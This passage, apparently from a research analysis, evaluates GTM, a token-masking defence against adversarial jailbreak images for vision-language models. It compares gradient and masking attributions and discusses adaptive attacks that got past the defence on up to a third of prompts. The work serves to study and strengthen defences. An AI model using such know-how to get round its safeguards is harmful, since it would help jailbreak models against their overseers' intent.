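| Target starts with a different word | Not given | 0.91% | 0.91% |
| Target starts with the model's own first word | Not given | 30.91% | 24.55% |
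| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The choice of score makes no difference when the first words differ, but the hidden-state score does better when they match, as the theory predicts. The first comparison with matching first words is weak evidence because its percentages are consistent with 34 and 27 successes out of 110 prompts. Even if these were separate samples, that gap would be only about one standard error.

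The tests on UltraBreak and JPS, two jailbreaks that steer the start of the reply, are more convincing. Their percentages are consistent with 520 prompts. With the hidden-state score, UltraBreak succeeds 41 times rather than 68, and JPS 105 times rather than 164. These gaps are about 2.7 and 4.2 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

But the probability score also did much better than the theory implies. If it couldn't distinguish adversarial tokens from ordinary ones under alignment, masking its top choices should have worked little better than masking tokens at random. Instead, masking them removed about four-fifths of UltraBreak's successes and two-thirds of JPS's. Either the first token's probability still carries much information about the attack, or zeroing almost any 5% of the tokens stops many of these jailbreaks. The comparison has no row for random tokens, so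 we can't tell which explanation is right.

In text models, Liu and colleagues did compare against random tokens. They zeroed the top 5%, 10% and 20% of input tokens in six models and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell on two tasks, story completion and translation. In all twelve combinations of model and task, zeroing tokens with a high hidden-state score had roughly three to six times the effect of zeroing random ones. In eight of the twelve, the hidden-state score also beat a score based on the correct word itself, even though the test measured that word's probability.

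The score's advantage over random choice depended partly on what replaced the chosen tokens. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens (filler that makes texts equally long) instead of zeros, the tokens chosen by the score still had about three to five times the effect of random ones on the LLaMA and Qwen models. On the smallest Gemma model, the advantage fell from three or four times to less than one and a half times. The texts were ordinary ones with no attack, but the result is somewhat relevant to GTM because Qwen2-VL's language model belongs to the same family as the Qwen models tested.

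### Whether the top tokens lie in the valleys

Zhang and colleagues use the masking curves to argue that critical tokens exist, and the gradient scores to find them. They don't report how many of the top-scoring tokens lie in the valleys of the masking curves. The two methods could identify different tokens even if the ranking theorem were true, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a token's vector, while a mask replaces the whole vector.

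A gradient can give a rough estimate of what zeroing token j would do:

$$\log P(\text{with } e_j = 0) - \log P \approx - \, e_j^{\top} \nabla_{e_j} \log P$$

The estimate depends on the token's length and on whether it points along the gradient, but GTM's score uses neither. Two tokens with equally large gradients therefore get similar scores, even if one is much longer and zeroing it does far more damage.

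The estimate itself can also be poor. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied gradient estimates of the effect of replacing a component inside a language model. One common error arises when attention is saturated. If a text token gives almost all its attention to one image token, a slight change to that image token barely affects the attention, so the gradient is small even though removing the image token would change the output a great deal. Another error arises when a component helps the output by one route and hurts it by another. A small mistake in estimating either effect can then make the total look like zero, even when the component matters.

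How often this happens varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports a weak correlation between gradient estimates and the effects of real replacement, with an R² of 0.27. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested models from five families. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects, depending on the model and the task. On one task with GPT-2, 70.1% of the top attention heads by gradient were also in the true list. On another, the head with the seventh-largest effect ranked 27th by gradient.

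These experiments replaced parts of text models, so the error rates may not carry over to image tokens. *GrAInS* (2025) found that integrated gradients worked better than the alternatives it tested for choosing influential tokens in text and vision-language models. This method averages the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the real input. It would be slower than GTM because each step needs its own backward pass.

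The closest comparison of gradient maps and masking maps in vision-language models is on chest X-rays. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven ways to locate the region an answer depends on, in six models. To establish that region, they kept a question only if removing the finding from the region experts had marked changed the model's answer and editing the rest of the image didn't.

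On one of the three collections, 60% of the area that occlusion marked was inside the correct region, but this covered only 37% of the region. Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, covered 81% of the region, but only 45% of the area it marked was correct. The two methods therefore marked quite different areas, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the eleven methods was reliable. The study didn't test GTM's score, and it used findings on X-rays rather than adversarial perturbations, but the result is a reason not to assume that gradients and masks will agree.

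Measuring the overlap for GTM would be quick. GTM adds 0.22 seconds per reply, so scoring an image with 110 prompts takes about 24 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues already have three curves to compare with the scores. Suppose the valleys in the curve for a 576-token image pointed to 20 critical tokens. On average, 29 randomly chosen tokens would include one of them, so if GTM's top 29 included ten, that would be strong evidence that both methods find the same thing. Because GTM's ranking depends on the prompt, the researcher should compare each prompt's top tokens with the windows that stop the attack for that prompt.

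A small overlap would mean that the attack survives losing any one window on the plateau but not losing 29 scattered tokens from it. It wouldn't mean that GTM fails, since the defence clearly lowers ASR.

Kramár and colleagues recommend making a shortlist with gradients and then testing it with real replacements. For GTM, zeroing each of the top 29 tokens separately for 110 prompts would take 3,190 replies, or about three hours. They also replace random groups of the remaining components to estimate what the gradient missed. On an adversarial image, zeroing random groups of the other 547 tokens would give the same kind of estimate and provide the missing random control.

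### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. Zhang and colleagues tried several on jailbreak images, and the table shows the most successful at each limit.

| Limit on the change to each pixel | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, GTM | Best adaptive attack, GTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.73% | 0.91% | 19.09% |
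| 64/256 | 68.18% | 0% | 31.82% |

If the test again used 110 prompts, successes rose from 1 to 21 at the smaller limit and from 0 to 35 at the larger one. GTM still offers some protection, but a defender who expects attackers to study the defence can't rely on an ASR near zero.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's approach. A less successful adaptive attack reached 4.55% and 26.36%, and another never worked. Zhang and colleagues' figures are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve, and a longer or better search might achieve more. The ordinary attacks could also have been stronger. The undefended ASR fell from 82.73% to 68.18% as the limit rose, but the best possible attack can't get worse with a larger limit, because any image that meets the smaller limit also meets the larger one.

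All the adaptive tests used jailbreaks, which don't require the model to produce exact wording. Making the model write one exact sentence despite the mask may be harder. Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive version of the fixed-sentence attack used for two of the three masking curves.

The adaptive results bear on whether attacks must concentrate on a few image tokens. The model could be the cause. If a few tokens influence the reply far more than the rest, almost any successful attack will have to use them, and an attack that avoids them will be much weaker. The concentration could also come from the usual way of making attacks, in which the optimiser relies on a few tokens because that is easiest and nothing penalises it.

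The figures fit a mixture of the two. Attackers who knew about GTM got past it on up to a third of the prompts, so a successful image doesn't always depend on the 5% of tokens with the highest scores. The 320-pixel moving square also supports this, because it kept some successes under GTM even though it was made without taking the defence into account. But the attackers who knew about GTM still had a much lower ASR than the ordinary attack has with no defence, which could reflect a real constraint in the model or just a short search.

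However, an attack that survives GTM isn't necessarily spread out. An adaptive image might still depend on a few tokens that happen to have low scores, in which case the attack is as concentrated as before and GTM fails only because the scores miss those tokens. The image might also have backup tokens that keep the attack working when others are masked.

The ASR of the adaptive images with no defence would show how much GTM reduces their success, but Zhang and colleagues' undefended figures match those for the ordinary attacks. If an adaptive image succeeds on 32% of prompts with or without GTM, masking the top 5% of tokens has no overall effect on it, but the attacker has had to accept a weaker attack. If it succeeds on 68% without GTM and 32% with it, the mask stops about half of its successes, and the attack still depends heavily on the top-scoring tokens.

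A sliding-window curve for an adaptive image would be even more informative, but none has been published. Narrow valleys away from the top-scoring tokens would mean that the attack is still concentrated in a few tokens but GTM no longer scores them highly. A flat curve would suggest that the attack has spread across many tokens or has backups, and masking progressively larger random sets of tokens would help distinguish these two cases.
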